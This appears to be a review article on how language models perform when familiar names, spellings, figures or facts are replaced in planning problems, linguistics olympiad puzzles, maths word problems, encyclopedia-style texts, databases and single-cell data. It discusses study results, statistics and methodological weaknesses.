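| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Go to an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| Go to an object, o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
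| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |

The chosen names hurt performance far more than random words did in the door task, but only slightly more for o4-mini in Blocksworld. Because the training selected names for the failures they caused, these scores indicate how badly a model can do, not how it usually does with unfamiliar names. They matter most where someone could tamper with names, such as in the descriptions of software tools that an AI agent relies on.

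These failures did not always come with longer reasoning. In the task of reaching an object, DeepSeek-R1 used self-correcting words such as "wait" about 61 times per problem with the original names, but about 4 times with the chosen vocabularies that made most plans fail. It seems to have detected fewer of its mistakes, or to have stopped checking for them.

### Translating the names back

Explaining the new names to a model tests whether understanding them is its only difficulty. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues added a full translation to GPT-4's prompt, explaining, for example, that "province object a" means that block a is clear. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems with misleading names, compared with 35% with plain names.

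Obadinma and Zhu had much more success in 2026 with a two-stage procedure. They first asked DeepSeek-R1 to use the rules to work out a plain name for each altered one, then rewrote the problem with its suggested names and asked it for a plan. In the task of reaching an object, DeepSeek-R1 recovered most of the meanings, even in vocabularies that had made most of its plans fail, and then solved most of the rewritten problems. The results for o4-mini and for Blocksworld were broadly similar, although the models recovered somewhat fewer names.

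GPT-4 had a dictionary but still had to read the problem and answer it in the strange vocabulary, while DeepSeek-R1 received a problem already in plain words. DeepSeek-R1 was also a much better planner to begin with.

Obadinma and Zhu conclude that models can understand a renamed problem but still fail to plan in it, perhaps because they struggle to interpret the names and plan at the same time. There is strong evidence that they can understand it, since DeepSeek-R1 could hardly have recovered the names without understanding the rules. But the rewritten problem is nearly the same as the original, so the model can use everything it has learned about keys, doors and blocks. Its success on the rewritten problem therefore does not show that it can plan without familiar names.

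Re-identification has a similar effect, except that the model does the translation unprompted, as QwQ-32B did when it recognised Blocksworld behind random strings. This is a good strategy, and worth suggesting to the model, when someone only wants a correct plan. But it prevents an evaluator from measuring how well the model plans without its prior.

### Why the results differ

Another study from 2026 found a much larger loss than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, on much easier problems. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced the names of actions and facts in stages:

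| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The score fell from 27 problems to 16. With so few problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 52–80% for the plain names and 26–55% for the fully renamed version. The overall decline is fairly clear, but the differences between neighbouring stages may be due to chance.

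The results probably differ mainly because the amount of reasoning differed. Qwen 2.5-72B is not a reasoning model, and Debnath and colleagues told it to return only the final list of actions, in at most 2,048 tokens. QwQ-32B needed about eight times that limit for an average renamed problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up to 32 times that limit. Obadinma and Zhu did test reasoning models, but with names designed to make them fail. The small loss that Corrêa and colleagues report therefore applies to a strong reasoning model with a high token limit and names not chosen to mislead it.

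*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) points out that, besides removing meaning, new names change how a model's text divides into tokens, which may affect performance by itself. A familiar word is often a single token, while a random string usually becomes several, so the model has more tokens to copy correctly and, in this case, less of its 2,048-token allowance left. Debnath and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute the whole decline to the loss of meaning on the grounds that renaming leaves the shortest solution of each problem unchanged.

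Whether the model writes a plan or a program may also matter. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, asked models to write a Python program that solves any problem in a domain. The models sometimes did better when the researchers replaced ordinary words with short symbols, so that "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)". A program can store and compare such symbols reliably, so the model doesn't have to keep track of them through a long plan. But *GenePlan* (2026) reports that removing the names made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are not reasoning models, far worse at writing working planning programs. Chen and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone draws firm conclusions.

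Recent scores on Mystery Blocksworld also vary widely between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without a planner, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. GPT-5.4's low score should not be attributed to the altered names, because the model also solved only 49% of delivery problems with ordinary names and averaged 28% across four sets of planning problems, compared with 77% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.4's settings may have limited how much it reasoned. A language model also graded each plan by comparing it with a reference solution, which risks rejecting a valid plan that takes a different route. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems into PDDL for a conventional planner, with several rounds of corrections, the system solved all of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

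## Linguistics puzzles in an altered spelling

Random names remove the meaning from a planning problem, but they also change how the text divides into tokens and make the problem look strange. Either change could lower a model's score. Khouja and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they changed the spelling of linguistics puzzles for their benchmark, LINGOLY-TOO. They tested several alternative explanations for the score gap and ran a randomised trial to find out whether the new spelling also made the puzzles harder for people.

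### How a puzzle works

The puzzles come from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO), a contest for school students. A typical puzzle gives some words or sentences in a language that contestants are unlikely to know, with English translations, and asks them to translate new ones. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) reproduce a puzzle from 2013 about Pali, an ancient language related to Sanskrit:

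| Pali | English |
|---|---|
| mahāmatto nisīdati | The minister sits down. |
| mahāmattam upasamkamanti | They visit the minister. |
| samano tathāgato hoti | The philosopher is enlightened. |
| samane attham pucchanti | They ask the philosophers the meaning. |
| upāsako pucchati | The disciple asks. |
| loko mahāmattassa | the minister's world |

In one question, the solver must translate "They sit down" into Pali. The verb "ask" is "pucchati" when the subject is "the disciple" and "pucchanti" when it is "they", so the singular ending "-ti" seems to become "-nti" in the plural. "Sits down" is "nisīdati", so the answer should be "nisīdanti".

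The solver needs no Pali to work this out. But a model that has learned Pali from its training data can write "nisīdanti" without using the examples, just as GPT-5 can answer a Welsh puzzle without working it out because it has already learned Welsh.

### Changing the spelling but keeping the rule

Khouja and colleagues took 82 UKLO puzzles and swapped the letters of each foreign language with one another, in up to six ways per puzzle. They also replaced language names with "Language X" and removed background information that might identify the language. The benchmark contains 1,005 original items and 5,990 altered ones.

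Altering the spelling applies renaming to letters. Replacing whole words with random strings, as in the planning tests, would make the Pali puzzle unsolvable, because "pucchati" and "pucchanti" would no longer share a stem and solvers could not work out the ending.

Swapping letters can also ruin a puzzle. One of the 82 concerns a Turkish suffix that means "without". It has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use:

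| Form | Used after |
|---|---|
| -sız | a, ı |
| -siz | e, i |
| -suz | o, u |
| -süz | ö, ü |

Speakers make the two vowels in each pair with the same lip shape and with the tongue similarly far forward or back. The suffix takes the vowel that matches. An acceptable swap therefore has to move each pair as a unit. For example, e and i can become o and u, which become ö and ü, which become a and ı, which become e and i. The next table applies this swap and a random one to the vowels of four Turkish words:

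| Meaning | Turkish | Pairs kept together | Random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| without a house | evsiz | ovsuz | uvsaz |
| without salt | tuzsuz | tüzsüz | tözsöz |
| without milk | sütsüz | sıtsız | setsez |
| without money | parasız | peresiz | pırısoz |

The words in the third column still follow the suffix rule. In the last column, u goes with "-saz" and ı with "-soz", and nothing about the sounds explains why. A solver could memorise these combinations but could not predict the suffix after a vowel missing from the examples. Eight vowels can be rearranged in 40,320 ways, but four pairs in only 24.

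Other puzzles needed different restrictions, so the team wrote separate rules for each. In Tadaksahak, for example, four hissing consonants could be swapped only with each other. The team also left the spelling of some loanwords unchanged. Many contestants had started solving a puzzle on the Taa language by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box", and a new spelling would have removed that clue.

The claim that an altered puzzle has the same structure as the original rests on expert judgement, whereas for Blocksworld the equivalent claim can be proved. Two team members with experience of linguistics olympiads checked the puzzles, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL) audited altered versions of six of them. The medallists confirmed that the same steps led to the answers, but both already knew the original puzzles, and all six were relatively easy.

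### Lower scores, especially for widely spoken languages

The best models got about 59% on the original versions, but none got more than 48% on the altered ones. GPT-5 scored highest on the altered versions, with 81% on the easiest of five levels and only about 31% on the hardest. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 44% on altered versions when it could think at length and 30% when it could not.

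Khouja and colleagues also calculated a stricter score. The ordinary altered score averages *s<sub>p</sub>*, the share of correct answers on version *p* of a question, over the altered versions. The stricter score takes the lowest value, min<sub>*p*</sub> *s<sub>p</sub>*. GPT-5's stricter score was only 29%, so it often solved a question in one spelling and failed it in another.

Some of this drop may be due to chance. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time, whatever the spelling, will get all six versions right only 53% of the time. The stricter score therefore reflects both sensitivity to spelling and ordinary variation between attempts.

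Scores fell most for languages that models are likely to know well. They dropped by 59 percentage points on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 57 on the Italian one. At the two hardest levels, the drop grew significantly with the language's number of speakers. This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes part of the drop, because an unfamiliar appearance alone should affect Japanese no more than a language with a few thousand speakers. But the drop varied widely between puzzles, and models scored higher on a few altered Tadaksahak and Navajo puzzles than on the originals.

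The scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers. In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, "kahmanama" means "your iguana" when speaking to several people. Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", which has the wrong form of the possessive in the wrong place. Partial credit would have rewarded it mainly for copying the word for "iguana", "kahma", from the puzzle. But a model that finds the right rule and then miscopies one letter also gets no credit. Such errors are probably more common in an unfamiliar spelling, so exact copying may be an auxiliary demand.

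### Puzzles without their examples

A model that answers a puzzle correctly without seeing the examples cannot have worked out the rule from them. *LINGOLY* (2024), the benchmark that LINGOLY-TOO extends, tested for this by removing the examples, and Khouja and colleagues did the same with both the original and altered spellings. Without the examples, GPT-4o got 8% of answers right on original versions and 2% on altered ones. Llama 3.3 70B got 5% and 3%. After excluding answers that are easier to guess, such as single digits and letters, GPT-4o's scores were 7% and 1%.

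In one case, GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" as "Aeth meddyg i Gymru", although the prompt contained no Welsh examples. The new spelling blocked nearly all such answers, as intended. Testing without examples probably understates how much prior knowledge helps, because a model that has the examples can also use its knowledge to choose between two rules that fit them.

Newer models can answer more without the examples. Majmudar and Filatova tested three models in March 2026 on 53 UKLO puzzles in their original spelling:

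| Correct answers | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 15.1% |

The scores with examples exclude puzzles that a model did not answer, which was 13 of the 53 for Claude. With no examples, each model still achieved more than a third of its usual score. The models may have known the language, guessed well or remembered the published answers, since the puzzles date from 2010 to 2025.

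Majmudar and Filatova also removed one example at a time, but the results can be hard to interpret, as the Pali puzzle shows. Its third sentence is the only one that contains "hoti" ("is"), a word that two of the eight questions depend on. Gemini got seven of the eight right both with and without that sentence, so it must have answered at least one of those two questions without an example of the word. It may have known Pali or remembered the puzzle. But one of the two questions asks for an English translation, and a solver could guess from the rest of the sentence that "hoti" means "is". Repeating the test in an altered spelling would help to separate these explanations, because a solver could still make that guess without being able to rely on knowledge of Pali.

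### Unusual tokens and unpublished puzzles

To test whether the change in tokens explains the gap, Khouja and colleagues gave the multilingual model Aya-23-35B both versions with the foreign words split up, either by dashes between the letters or by making every letter a separate token:

| Correct answers | Usual tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
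| Altered | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Score gap | 3.7 points | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

They conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the gap, since splitting the words did not raise the altered scores. The results in the table weaken that conclusion. When both versions were split in the same way, the gap shrank by half or more, because the original versions lost most of their advantage.

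The experiment cannot separate the effect of tokenisation from that of knowledge. A model learns what a word means from the tokens that usually represent it, so splitting those tokens may also keep the model from using its knowledge of the word. The experiment also used a single older model that got fewer than one answer in ten right, and splitting the words increased the number of responses that the researchers could not process.

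Contamination is easier to rule out. Khouja and colleagues obtained five difficult puzzles from the 2025 contest before UKLO put them online:

| Correct answers | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% | 8% |

All four models did worse on the altered versions, although none could have memorised the answers. Five puzzles are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the result suggests that knowing a language can help even when the puzzle is new.

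### A trial with people

An unfamiliar spelling might make a puzzle harder for anyone. Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people online who had a degree and spoke only English. They randomly assigned each person one of six puzzles, in either the original or an altered spelling, and allowed up to 45 minutes. They also replaced some words to make the answers harder to look up. In the Kabyle puzzle, for example, "to run" became "to steal", which follows the same verb pattern.

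People averaged 21.7% on the original versions and 16.0% on the altered ones, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. The evidence for a real effect is borderline, with *P* = 0.041 in one test and *P* = 0.059 in another that allowed for differences between the puzzles.

The paper gives two different comparisons with models. According to the main text, models fell from 45% to 37% on the same six puzzles, and reasoning models lost about as much as people did. According to the appendix, models fell from 28% to 15%, about twice the human drop. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The appendix also gives the results for each puzzle:

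| Correct answers, original → altered | People | Models | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 40% → 45% | 47% → 28% | 21% |
| Umbrian | 19% → 12% | 30% → 19% | 0% |
| Kabyle | 28% → 12% | 24% → 20% | 5% |
| Tariana | 7% → 0% | 14% → 4% | 0% |
| Ligurian | 23% → 25% | 45% → 17% | 29% |
| Amele | 15% → 3% | 8% → 3% | 0% |

Models' scores fell most on Ligurian and Warlpiri, the two puzzles on which people did slightly better in the altered spelling. If the altered spelling harmed people and models in the same way, both should have had trouble with the same puzzles. Ligurian is a Romance language of Italy, so models could use what they had learned from related languages. But each human score comes from only 13 to 15 people, and on Ligurian people did worse than random guessing in both spellings.

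These low scores also complicate the overall comparison. People's scores fell by 5.7 points, about a quarter of their original score, while models' scores fell from 45% to 37%, about a fifth of theirs. Simply subtracting the human drop from the models' drop could therefore mislead.

The drop in human scores may have causes besides the difficulty of an unfamiliar spelling. People may have made less effort on the altered puzzles, since they tended to spend less time on them (*P* = 0.071). The altered spelling may also have kept them from using words they already knew. For example, the Umbrian puzzle included the Latin words "populum" and "urbs", which an English speaker might connect with "population" and "urban".

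The trial used only the two easiest levels, which UKLO designs for children aged 10 to 14. More than 70% of the benchmark's items come from the two hardest levels. Nobody has measured how much the new spelling hinders people at those levels, and an experienced contestant might react differently from someone who has never seen such a puzzle.

### New puzzles in 2026

There appear to be no published LINGOLY-TOO scores for models released in 2026. The best recent evidence comes from new puzzles in their original spelling. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five problems from that year's individual contest at the IOL before they were published. IOL jury members graded the answers and the explanations.

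Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. A gold medal required 70. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Sánchez and colleagues also combined the best answers of four mid-sized open models, but these earned only 20.3 points, too few for an honourable mention.

The jury also found weaknesses that scoring only the final answers would miss. In a puzzle about colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini's early answers gave a wrong theory of how the words are formed. When asked for the theory directly in a later question, Gemini gave the correct one. Contestants more often produced one compact analysis that explained all the data.

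Sánchez and colleagues then tested seven models on the puzzles without the language names and background information. The changes in score ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 7.4, and none was statistically significant. Only the Yélî Dnye puzzle showed a clear average loss, of 5.8 points, partly because "dnye" means "language", so the name helps with one of the answers.

This is a much weaker alteration than a new spelling, because a model can still recognise the words. In a separate test, nine models picked the real word of a puzzle's language from four options between 37.5% and 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The medal-level scores do show that the best models can solve difficult puzzles they have never seen, in languages with little text online. The best models could therefore probably now score well above GPT-5's 48% in an altered spelling, but whether their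 score gap has also narrowed is unknown.

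## Texts and tables with names and figures replaced

Altered spelling makes a text look strange as well as unfamiliar. Replacing names and figures with fictitious ones avoids most of this strangeness, because the surrounding sentences stay ordinary.

### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics word problems that models may have seen in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. One problem involves 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The solver adds up the known toys and subtracts them from the total to find the number of bouncy balls, 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The template keeps these steps and changes the quantities.

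Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Scores stayed closer to the original scores when only the names changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) criticize these results on statistical grounds, because scores on only 100 original problems are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Phi-3.5-mini's 88% runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes its score on the new versions. By their test, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did better. The templates also made the arithmetic harder. The toy template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can never produce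 the original 62. They estimate that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, close to its overall drop of 5.9.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models and found a significant change in eight. In four of those, the change was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a solver who understands a problem should still solve it whenever the names change, apart from rare slips. This may be a fair standard for new names, but it does not account for the effect of larger numbers.

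In another test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to each problem, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) rebuilt this test and used GPT-5.5 to remove clauses that could reasonably affect the answer. On the 117 questions that remained, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most 2 points, which chance could explain. The filter may have kept the easiest clauses. But GPT-4o was used in both tests, so its smaller drop cannot be due to a better model. Ambiguous clauses probably caused much of the original drop.

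### A passage about an invented country

School problems contain few facts that a model could know in advance. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to 100 texts full of such facts, mostly the openings of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. They made ten fictitious versions of each text.

One fictitious version evidently began as the article on France. This table sets some of its replacements beside the French facts:

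| | Real | Fictitious |
|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Velanthor |
| Year of liberation | 1944 | 1938 |
| Regime that followed | Fourth Republic | Tessarine Commonwealth |
| War that ended it | Algerian War | Telvoran Conflict |
| Current regime | Fifth Republic | Sovereign Pact Stability Council |
| Founder | Charles de Gaulle | Tarvien Molquesp |
| Year of founding | 1958 | 1949 |
| Years from liberation to current regime | 14 | 11 |

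The last row gives the answer to one of the questions. Both versions require the same subtraction, but a model that relied on memorized French history would answer 14 for Velanthor.

Careless replacement could make a text contradict itself, so the researchers wrote rules for each text. If a text reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new figures must also add up. Events must stay in order, and a year must fall within any century that the text gives for it. New values come from ranges around the real ones, to avoid implausible values such as a lifespan of 800 years. A program then chooses numbers that satisfy all the rules.

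Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the invented names, and the team searched Wikipedia and the web to check that none already existed. Claude also drafted the questions and answers, but human reviewers had to correct almost half of them.

These names usually show what kind of thing they stand for, unlike the codes that hide gene names in biological data. "Tarvien Molquesp", for example, is recognisably a person. However, the text calls the Sovereign Pact Stability Council a "semi-presidential system", a term that suits a republic better than a council. Awkward sentences like this could make the fictitious version harder to read, apart from any difficulty caused by the missing knowledge.

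### Results for nine models

Each text has 12 questions of four types. Extraction questions ask for something the text states directly. The other three types require arithmetic, reasoning about time, or some other inference. Each type includes one question whose answer changes with the replacements, one whose answer stays the same, and one the text does not answer, in which case the model should say so.

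The table gives the score gap in percentage points for the questions whose answers change, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Arithmetic | Time | Other inference | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 (2.1 to 12.4) | 6.7 (3.1 to 10.8) | 9.6 (4.6 to 15.1) | 3.1 (−0.8 to 7.3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7 (0.2 to 9.4) | 7.4 (4.0 to 11.3) | 11.8 (4.9 to 18.8) | 7.8 (3.7 to 12.5) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.8 (0.5 to 9.3) | 4.8 (0.6 to 9.3) | 11.3 (4.5 to 18.2) | 7.0 (2.6 to 12.0) |
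| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.3 (0.8 to 10.2) | 4.4 (0.0 to 9.2) | 10.0 (2.5 to 17.7) | 5.0 (1.7 to 9.0) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6.5 (1.5 to 11.8) | 2.6 (−2.9 to 8.3) | 10.4 (5.0 to 16.1) | 5.4 (0.9 to 10.3) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 6.9 (0.7 to 13.2) | 4.6 (−1.0 to 10.3) | 8.1 (1.4 to 15.1) | 4.2 (1.4 to 7.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.0 (−3.6 to 9.5) | 4.1 (−1.4 to 9.7) | 12.6 (6.4 to 19.1) | 1.9 (−2.4 to 6.2) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 1.4 (−6.5 to 9.2) | 15.6 (7.8 to 23.2) | 7.4 (0.0 to 14.6) | 9.3 (4.8 to 13.6) |
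| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 4.0 (−4.6 to 12.9) | 3.7 (−4.1 to 11.5) | 15.7 (6.5 to 24.8) | 6.0 (−0.1 to 12.0) |

Every model did worse on the fictitious texts in every column. With the three reasoning types combined, the nine models' gaps ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 points, and all were significant. The intervals for single types are too wide to rank the models, but eight of the nine had their largest gap on other inference. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and date questions follow patterns that models are trained on, while inference questions vary more, but they did not test this explanation.

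Over all 12 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made nearly 1.8 times as many mistakes (7.7% instead of 4.3%).

On the reasoning types, only three models did significantly worse on the questions whose answers stay the same. If invented names simply made the texts harder to read, scores on these questions should have dropped about as much as on the others. The result suggests that much of the gap comes from losing knowledge that bears on the answer, though the comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different questions.

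### Whether models recited the real answer

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered the question about Velanthor incorrectly, but it gave 9, not the real-world answer of 14. Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer on a fictitious text matched the real-world answer. A model that recalled facts instead of reasoning should often make this mistake. The reported rate on the reasoning questions was between 1.0% and 3.2%.

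These rates understate how common such answers were among the failures, because they are averages over all questions, with a zero for any question that a model never got wrong. Since each question has ten fictitious versions, one can calculate an upper limit on the share of such answers from the rates and the number of failures. At most 19% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures can have repeated the real answer, and the limit is lower for the other eight models.

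A text about Velanthor does not prompt a model to recall French history, so the researchers also tested four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the dates and other figures. The reported rates of reciting the old answer were still only 2.0% to 3.2%, although for Claude the upper limit rises to 28%.

This is good evidence against plain recall as the main cause of the failures, but it is weaker evidence about how knowledge contributed to success on the real texts. When a text agrees with what a model has learned, that knowledge may help it find the right sentence or notice a slip. On a fictitious text, the model would lose this help and make ordinary mistakes, such as subtracting the wrong year, which would produce a score gap with hardly any recited answers.

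Tighidet and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and their other checks do not settle it. On questions whose answers stayed the same, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did significantly worse when only the names changed, and Qwen3.5-35B did when only the figures changed. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, texts whose names were more common in the training data did not have larger gaps (correlation −0.10, interval −0.25 to 0.03). But the texts were all about well-known subjects, which may have left too little variation to reveal a link.

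### Mixed texts and longer reasoning

The team also tested texts with only some of the names and figures replaced, which mixed real facts with invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real texts, 91.9% with 80% of the names and figures replaced, and 92.3% with all of them replaced. Five of the other six models in this test also scored lowest on a mixed text, and scored less than a point higher when everything was replaced. Mixed texts might be hardest because they contradict a model's training data about things that are still recognisable, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

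More reasoning did not close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for reasoning effort:

| Effort | Real texts | Fictitious texts | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 points |
| Medium | 94.3% | 89.9% | 4.4 points |
| High | 92.7% | 88.3% | 4.4 points |

The differences between the three gaps are not significant. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which was trained in long reasoning, scored higher than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on both kinds of text. On the reasoning questions, it scored 15.0 points higher on the real texts and 12.6 points higher on the fictitious ones.

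In the syllogism tests, by contrast, chain-of-thought reasoning removed most of the believability effect. Prior knowledge often misled the models there, but in MemoReason it mostly helps on the real texts, and extra reasoning can draw on it too.

### A database with changed entries

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, kept the real names but contradicted the facts about them. They took a football database and swapped facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' nationalities. The prompt included the relevant tables and told the model to use only those. The test has 214 pairs of questions at three levels:

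- Level 1 requires reading one row of one table, for example to find a country's capital.
- Level 2 requires following links between tables, for example from a player to a country and from there to its continent.
- Level 3 requires first working out which rows matter, for example by finding a player's last transfer before a certain date.

These are the scores of six of the ten models, in rounded percentages:

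| Original → altered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98 → 100 | 95 → 89 | 95 → 89 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 95 → 85 | 77 → 58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 → 97 | 90 → 70 | 66 → 55 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97 → 98 | 92 → 72 | 59 → 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89 → 69 | 78 → 35 | 41 → 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 74 → 57 | 30 → 16 | 30 → 28 |

GPT-5.4-Mini's score did not drop on simple lookup, but it fell by 10 points at Level 2 and 19 at Level 3. The model could therefore read an entry that contradicted what it had learned in training, but it used such entries less reliably in longer problems.

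One reason is that every extra step is another chance to replace an entry with a remembered fact. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p* on the original data and a lower probability *q* on the altered data. If the steps are independent, the gap after *n* steps is

*p*<sup>*n*</sup> − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.95, the gap is 4 points after one step and about 18 after five. The prompt may have made this worse, because it asked for the answer before the explanation and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

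The formula also explains why the gap can shrink again. As *n* grows, both scores approach zero, so the difference between them does too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 43 points at Level 2 but only 9 at Level 3, where it scored 41% on the original data. GPT-5.4-Mini is the only model in the table whose gap clearly rises at both steps. Its gap is 8 of 79 questions at Level 2 and 14 of 74 at Level 3, so even the second rise could be chance.

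Wang and Liu read the explanations for changed answers and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge. Unlike Tighidet and colleagues, they did not count how many wrong answers matched the original facts, so it is unclear how often the models relied on memory and how often they failed to follow the altered material.

### Why both versions need the same questions

Earlier tests with fictitious texts often used different questions in the two conditions. Tighidet and colleagues give the example of CofCA, which Jian Wu and colleagues released in 2024. Let *R*(*Q*) be a model's score on a set of questions *Q* with real facts, and *F*(*Q*) its score with fictitious facts. If the real set is *Q*₁ and the fictitious set is *Q*₂, the measured gap is

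*R*(*Q*₁) − *F*(*Q*₂) = [*R*(*Q*₁) − *F*(*Q*₁)] + [*F*(*Q*₁) − *F*(*Q*₂)].

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the facts. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two sets, which could produce the whole gap even if the model used no prior knowledge. In a paired design, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the same questions, so the second bracket is zero. Pairing also allows the test for recited answers, because every fictitious question has a real answer to compare with. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed parallel worlds to separate reasoning from knowledge.

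A paired analysis can also detect smaller effects, because it removes the variation in difficulty between questions. This may partly explain why Długosz and colleagues, who linked each school problem to its variants, found more significant changes than Ivanova and colleagues, who did not.

Some pairs match more closely than others. MemoReason keeps the sentences, the question and the calculation the same. Wang and Liu keep the template of each question the same, but their program fills in the names separately for each database, so two paired questions may concern different players or clubs. Even close pairing doesn't remove auxiliary demands such as copying a long invented name.

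### "None of the other answers"

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can remove the familiar answer and leave the question unchanged. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. For a question about the capital of Australia with the options Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, the solver has to reject all three cities. The accuracy of 16 models fell by between 10% and 93%, with several below chance, though models trained for reasoning lost much less. Accuracy fell more on public questions than on private ones, which suggests some contamination. This control blocks recognition of the right option but not knowledge, since anyone who knows that the capital is Canberra can see that it is missing. It also penalises a model that simply tends to avoid choosing "none".

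## Scientific data with the variable names hidden

An AI agent asked to compute an answer from a file of measurements may already know it from published research on the variables. Hiding the variable names can show whether the agent can analyse the data, but it can also take away knowledge that a scientist would rightly use. A passage about a fictitious country avoids this problem because it still contains every fact needed to answer the questions about it.

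### Changing the evidence behind a question

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents on *single-cell data*, which record how active each gene is in each of many individual cells. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs it on the data and reads the results. The questions come from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions about the findings of published studies. Zhang and Li used the 18 questions whose official answers they could confirm by computing a single statistic from the supplied data. The agents had no internet access.

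One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. The statistic for this question is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value. Zhang and Li fixed the statistic for each question in advance. They then made three further versions of the data and recomputed the statistic to check that each change had worked:

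| Data | Change | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 |
| Evidence intact | Cells and genes in a new order, cells and donors relabelled | PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None |
| Evidence reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 |

Zhang and Li also had to hide that they had changed anything. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, so they passed every version, including the original, through the same program to remove such traces.

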